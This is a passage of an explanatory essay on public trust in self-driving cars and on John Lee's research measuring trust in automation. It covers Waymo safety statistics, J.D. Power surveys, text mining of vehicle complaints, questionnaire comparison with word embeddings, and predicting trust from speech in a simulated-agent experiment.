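### Making the car observable and directable

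Lee advises making self-driving cars observable and directable so that people dread them less. An observable car lets people see what it has detected and what it is about to do, for example with a display that shows a cyclist it is slowing down for. A directable car lets people influence what it does, perhaps by telling it to pull over or take a different route. The advice happens to address both of Slovic's factors, since seeing what the car is doing makes it less unknown and directing it restores some control.

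A passenger can have some control over a car without taking over the driving, for example by asking it to leave more room behind a truck. Lee distinguishes control to achieve a goal from control to learn, to signal intentions to others, and to feel capable.

In JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), consumers considered an emergency button and the ability to set the route beforehand among the most important features of a robotaxi service. This suggests that people want these features, but it doesn't show that the features reduce dread.

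They could also reduce it too much. A reassuring display might cause overtrust by making a badly designed car feel safe. Lee also calls in the slides for communicating capability through performance, so a display should show when the car is having difficulty. Even accurate knowledge may not be enough, since Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that drivers who understood their automation's capabilities did not always use it properly.

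Some failures may reduce trust more than their consequences would suggest. Lee cites research in which people lost trust in automated aids that failed at tasks they found easy themselves. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Most drivers would expect to recognize a closed road, so such mistakes could reduce trust in Waymo more than its crash statistics would restore it.

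### Safer cars, flat confidence

Those statistics are much better than anything available to the drivers who answered in 2016 and 2017. Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo made this comparison itself, and it left freeways out of the human figures and raised the human count of injury crashes to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

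An independent IIHS analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), likewise found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. For all crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where there was little data and the rate was 4% higher than for humans. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so Waymo's good record is no reason to trust self-driving cars in general.

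Public confidence has hardly changed. JD Power's index of comfort with self-driving vehicles was 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as in 2024 and two points higher than in 2023. People were better informed, however, as 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. They worried most about personal safety, how the car would handle an emergency, and how it would perform in bad weather or heavy traffic. Trust also depended on what was at stake, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food and 31% to transport children.

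The index can't extend the 2016 and 2017 results because it measures something else. For those results, J.D. Power asked recent buyers of new vehicles how much they would trust a vehicle's ability to drive itself. The index combines willingness to buy with several kinds of comfort, and J.D. Power now surveys vehicle owners in general. A score of 39 does not mean 39% of people trust the cars. The index has also changed slightly, from six components in 2023 to seven in 2026.

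### Does riding build trust?

In 2018, Kolodge devoted a slide to the question "Trust or Experience First?" A year earlier, Kolodge had told WardsAuto that consumers would need to experience automated driving firsthand to fully understand it.

People who have ridden in robotaxis are more confident in them. JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023) gives an index score of 67 for people who had ridden in one in Phoenix or San Francisco, and 37 for people who had not. In the 2024 study, JD Power found that 76% of riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 34% of non-riders who had seen robotaxis in their own city and 20% of the general population. The company concludes that experience is a main driver of trust.

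The gap could also arise because people who already trust robotaxis are more likely to try one. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people in a city trust robotaxis, and that riding in one changes nobody's mind. If 20 of those 30 try one, and five of the other 70 do, then 80% of riders trust robotaxis (20 of 25), compared with 13% of non-riders (10 of 75).

Self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation. If riders were just the most trusting residents of an otherwise average city, non-riders there should be less confident than the general population, but in the 2024 study they were more confident. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured them. Residents of the robotaxi cities may also have been more comfortable with the technology from the start, since JD Power had found greater comfort in the West in 2023.

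What people notice about the driving is another hint that experience matters. In a 2023 JD Power study of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one, those who thought robotaxis drove better than humans associated them with obeying traffic laws, while those who thought they drove worse mentioned collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops. Most of the drivers in Lee and Kolodge's study lacked the experience to judge performance in this way.

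A better test would offer free rides to people chosen at random and measure their trust before and after, along with that of a similar group who got no ride. The flat national index doesn't show whether riding builds trust, because it could barely change even if riding won over nearly everyone who tried it. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Sataua, but many of those passengers were probably regulars in a handful of cities.

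## Lee's other uses of text analysis and machine learning

Lee used software to sort free text both before and after the J.D. Power surveys. The earlier project grouped written complaints about vehicles. In the later ones, Lee and colleagues tried to estimate how much an individual trusts a machine from how they talk to it.

### Complaints to the safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, keeps a database of complaints that vehicle owners write in their own words. Ghazizadeh, McDonald and Lee (2014), in *Text mining to decipher free-response consumer complaints*, looked for groups of similar problems in it and for changes over time. They used latent semantic analysis, which is older than topic modeling but starts from the same kind of word counts. The method puts the counts in a table $X$, with a row for each word and a column for each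 complaint, and splits the table into three parts by singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra:

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top \approx U_k\Sigma_k V_k^\top$$

Each column of $U$ is a pattern of words that tend to appear together, $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each pattern, and $V$ shows how strongly each complaint follows it. The analyst keeps the $k$ strongest patterns and discards the rest, so a complaint ends up with $k$ coordinates instead of thousands of word counts. With five invented complaints and $k = 2$:

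| Complaint | "tire" | "tread" | "airbag" | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and C have no words in common, so their raw counts don't show that they are related. But B uses both "tire" and "tread", so the strongest pattern is the two words appearing together. The discarded pattern distinguished the two words, and without it A and C have the same coordinates. This helps when owners describe one defect in different words, but it can also merge two defects that owners describe in similar words.

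Ghazizadeh and colleagues then applied hierarchical clustering. The method usually starts with every text in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, which produces a tree. Where the analyst cuts the tree determines the number of clusters. Each text belongs to only one cluster, whereas in a topic model a complaint could be half about tires and half about airbags.

They found eight clusters of fatal incidents and six of injury incidents. Both sets had an airbag cluster with the same most frequent terms, but the circumstances of the incidents differed in ways those terms alone didn't show. Complaints clearly increased around the Ford/Firestone tire recall and Toyota's recall over unintended acceleration.

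Ghazizadeh and colleagues caution that the recall announcements and media attention may account for part of these increases. An owner who hears about a recall may report an old incident or blame the recalled part for an unrelated one. This is a serious weakness because they wanted to help detect defects earlier, and a cluster can serve as a warning only if it grows before the recall. The growth of the self-driving accidents topic after the Tesla crash is ambiguous for much the same reason.

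### Comparing 46 trust questionnaires

J.D. Power measured trust with a single question, but researchers have written dozens of longer questionnaires. *Measuring trust* (Alsaid, Li and colleagues, 2023), with Lee as senior author, compares 46 of them to help researchers choose one. Of these, 27 are about trust in automation, 14 about trust in other people and five about trust in online shopping. Together they contain 626 items (questions or statements).

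They compared the wording using word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 100 of them in this study, that gives a word a position in a space where words used in similar surroundings are close together. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "mailbox", for example. Alsaid and colleagues took ready-made embeddings from GloVe, a method that calculates them from how often words occur near each other, in this case in Wikipedia and a large archive of news. A common measure of how close two words are is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $a$ and $b$:

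$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each item's embedding is a weighted average of its words' embeddings, with more weight on words that are common in that item and rare in the others. Alsaid and colleagues first removed words such as "system" and "consumer" so that the comparison would depend more on a questionnaire's description of trust than on the people or things it covers.

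The words "reliable" and "perform" were typical of questionnaires about automation, while "honest" and "cheat" were typical of those about people. The automation questionnaires seem to emphasize performance, as did J.D. Power's question about a vehicle's "ability".

To measure how much ground a questionnaire covers, Alsaid and colleagues calculated its spread, the average distance of its items from their central point:

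$$\mathrm{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e_i - \bar e\rVert$$

Here $e_i$ is the position of item $i$, $\bar e$ is the central point and $n$ is the number of items. A questionnaire with one item has a spread of zero. A seven-item questionnaire about an online vendor has a spread of only 4, because its items all ask about past experience with the vendor in similar words. Rotter's 25-item questionnaire about trust in other people, which asks about the future, society and ethical scenarios, has a spread of 52. Length alone doesn't determine spread, since one automation questionnaire with 36 items scores 27 and another with five items scores 32.

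Alsaid and colleagues recommend a narrow questionnaire for studying one quality, such as reliability, and a wide one for studying several. But spread measures how varied the wording is, which can differ from how varied the ideas are. The team partly attributes the wide spread of questionnaires about people to hypothetical scenarios that use words from different contexts. Three items about honesty, set in a shop, a courtroom and an election, could therefore be far apart while measuring one quality. Spread also does not show whether a questionnaire measures trust well, which the study leaves for researchers to check.

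The study also produced a trust lexicon, a list of words that could help software find talk about trust in speech or written comments. Alsaid and colleagues picked the 20 words that most distinguished the questionnaires from everyday English, then added each word's five nearest neighbors among the GloVe embeddings. They give an example of how this can go wrong, in which "degree", a common word in the questionnaires, brought in "postgraduate". The word presumably appears in the questionnaires in phrases like "to what degree", while in Wikipedia it often refers to university qualifications.

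Alsaid and colleagues chose GloVe partly because it takes context into account, but it does so only while calculating the embeddings. Each word then has the same embedding in every sentence, so the software can't distinguish between different meanings of "degree". Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. For example, "honest" and "cheat" appeared in the same cluster. The lexicon is therefore better suited to finding passages about trust than to determining whether the speaker feels trust. Alsaid and colleagues suggest having people check what the software proposes.

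### Asking about trust in conversation

While that comparison was still in draft, Lee and colleagues were already using it to design an alternative to questionnaires. Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, proposed having a software agent ask people about their trust in open conversation. They gave four reasons:

- Filling in a questionnaire interrupts the task, so it is hard to repeat often enough to follow changes in trust.
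- A statement such as "the system is suspicious" puts an idea in people's heads, and they may judge the system by it.
- The order and balance of positive and negative items can bias the answers in the automation's favor.
- Questionnaires written for older machines may not suit people's relationships with newer ones.

People answering an open prompt have to recall what happened and put it in their own words, while people responding to a ready-made statement only have to recognize an attitude, and will answer even if they have no strong opinion. J.D. Power's comment box had some of the advantages of an open prompt, but it didn't allow follow-up questions. One driver felt uncomfortable and "can't explain it", and an agent could have asked that driver when the feeling was strongest.

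Li and colleagues would have the agent start with a broad question, then ask about theoretically important ideas, such as the system's performance. If someone said they didn't really like the system, the agent would ask what made them dislike it. The nondirective questions come from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who used them to encourage clients to explain themselves.

Their procedure for writing the prompts has ten steps. In the first six, they select questionnaires by subject, kind of trust measured and citation count, then collect all the items. In the next three, they convert the words to embeddings, group them by hierarchical clustering and find a general term near the center of each cluster. For a cluster containing "reliable" and "dependable", for instance, the term might be "performance". The last step is to write questions around these terms.

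It's a sensible way to avoid loaded words, but the vocabulary still comes from questionnaires that Li and colleagues considered potentially outdated, and selecting them by citations favors older ones. A question about performance also steers the conversation, though less than one that uses the word "suspicious." The larger problem was that they hadn't yet worked out how to score the answers. They also warned that conversation doesn't suit people who are very busy, have little time or can't use their hearing for it. A driver who suddenly has to take over from an automated car would be busy and short of time.

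### Predicting trust from words and voice

In the next study, Li (2023) tried to turn the answers into a trust score. *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, a dissertation that Lee supervised, describes an online experiment in which 24 people, with an average age of about 24, operated a carbon dioxide removal system in a simulated space habitat. A talking agent called Bucky recommended which procedure to run. Bucky was always right in half of the 12 tasks and right only 20% of the time in the other half, which was meant to produce large differences in trust.

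After each task, Bucky asked participants six questions, such as how they would describe choosing the procedure and what they thought of Bucky's performance. Participants then rated their trust on a 12-item questionnaire with a seven-point scale, averaging 5.78 with the reliable Bucky and 4.37 with the unreliable one. Li, Erickson, Cross and Lee wanted to predict these ratings from the spoken answers.

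They used 20 features of each answer, 13 from the voice and seven from the words. Most of the voice features describe one of the following:

- The fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch.
- The formants, frequencies at which the sound is strongest, which shift with the position of the tongue and lips.
- The mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the sound's spectrum in a way that imitates human hearing.

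The word features include the length of the answer and several measures of sentiment. One of these accounts for nearby words, so "happy" counts as negative in "I am not happy".

Li and colleagues tried eight algorithms on the words, the voice and both together. These are the adjusted R² values for four of them:

| Algorithm | Words | Voice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
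| k-nearest neighbors | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Boosted linear model | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data. Each tree splits the answers repeatedly, perhaps first by sentiment and then by pitch, so it can detect combinations that a linear model misses. The random forest outperformed the other algorithms when words and voice were combined, but others had higher values for words alone and for voice alone. Aptima's *Award recognizes students for outstanding human factors research* gives a slightly lower figure of 0.67 for an earlier version of the study, which won a student prize in 2022.

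### What an adjusted R² of 0.71 means

R² compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average rating:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

The actual ratings are $y_i$, the predictions are $\hat y_i$ and the average is $\bar y$. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1. The adjustment penalizes a model for using many features, but with $n = 810$ answers and $p = 20$ features it lowers the figure by less than 0.01. A value of 0.71 means that the squared errors were 71% smaller than those from always guessing the average, not that 71% of the predictions were right. The typical error was 0.56 standard deviations, or roughly three quarters of a point on the seven-point scale.

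A model could partly predict the trust ratings just by detecting which Bucky the person had worked with, but the averages and standard deviations imply that this would explain only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Li also ran the models separately within each condition, and a random forest reached 0.71 for the reliable Bucky and 0.87 for the unreliable one. So the model seems to predict differences in trust between people, or between moments, as well as the difference between the two Buckys.

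Li used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. She kept all of a participant's answers in the same part, so no speaker was in both the training and the test data. This matters because formants and pitch depend partly on anatomy. If a speaker were in both sets, the model could recognize the voice and predict that person's usual rating without detecting any trust.

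The sample is smaller than its 810 answers suggest, because they came from only 24 speakers and had at most 288 separate ratings. Each test therefore used only two or three speakers, and answers given after the same task shared a rating. Li also picked the best of 24 combinations of algorithm and features by their scores in the same cross-validation, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the one chosen. Predicting strangers' trust with an R² of 0.71, let alone 0.87, would be impressive, so the study deserves repeating with new speakers.

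### Was it really measuring trust?

The sentiment of the words, adjusted for negation, was the most important feature overall, followed by formants, the cepstral coefficients and variation in pitch. But within each condition, a voice feature ranked first. Li concludes that words accounted for most of the large difference between the two Buckys and that the voice gave finer detail.

Participants with higher trust tended to have higher first and second formants. Li suggests that people who trust the agent may sound more excited and positive, may smile as they talk, or may happen to choose words with different vowels. If the vowels explain the pattern, it may not hold in conversations about other topics.

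Li also estimates that about 17% of the agent's effect on trust passed through the sentiment of people's answers. This calculation assumes that the way people talk affects their trust, but the study is based on the more plausible idea that trust affects the way people talk. Li's experiment varied Bucky's reliability but didn't control how people talked, so it can't show which affects the other.

A bigger reservation is that the study doesn't show that software can detect trust in ordinary talk. Bucky asked people how it was doing, and someone who has just praised an agent's performance will probably give it a good rating a minute later. The word analysis also left out answers with no sentiment words, and fewer than half of the 1,806 recordings remained in the combined data. Such a system might get very little usable speech from a terse driver.

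The models learned to predict ratings from a questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, which Li and colleagues had criticized in 2020 for items like "the system is suspicious". A model trained on those ratings can inherit their biases, but it could still be useful because it would spare people the interruption of filling in the questionnaire.

### From measuring trust to adjusting it

In another analysis of the Bucky experiment, Li found that participants' trust diverged when the agent was unreliable. Accounting for their general tendency to trust automation or be complacent about it raised the R² for their ratings only from 0.40 to 0.41. A model that let the effect of reliability vary by person and change with experience reached 0.84. That figure measures the model's fit to these 24 people, so it isn't comparable with the random forest's 0.71 for speakers not in its training data. Still, the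 results suggest that a questionnaire given beforehand is a poor substitute for checking people's trust as they go along.

Li's longer-term aim is an agent that notices when someone trusts it too much or too little and responds. It might use more negative words and lower formants to temper overtrust, for example. For that it would need to know more than how much the person trusts it. Li cites a definition by Okamura and Yamada, in which overtrust occurs when

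$$\hat P_A > P_H > P_A$$

Suppose the agent, Bucky, has a 20% chance of doing a task correctly ($P_A$) and a participant working alone has a 60% chance ($P_H$). A participant who estimates Bucky's chance ($\hat P_A$) at 70% overtrusts it. One who estimates it at 50% doesn't, because they correctly judge that they would do better to rely on themselves. Lee and See would say that both overtrust Bucky, since both estimates exceed its actual chance of being right.

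A rating of 5 out of 7 isn't a probability, so it would have to be converted to fit either definition. The experimenters also knew exactly how reliable Bucky was because they had set its reliability. The makers of a self-driving car would have to estimate how well it handles each situation, and if their estimate was too high, the car could persuade a passenger to drop justified doubts.

Bucky followed a fixed decision tree, so its conversations were short and simple. Li expected chatbots such as ChatGPT to provide richer material, and today's language models could ask better follow-up questions. The most recent paper on the University of Wisconsin-Madison's profile page, *John Lee*, is a 2025 study of influencing trust in a different way, by telling pharmacists how uncertain an AI system is when it identifies pills.
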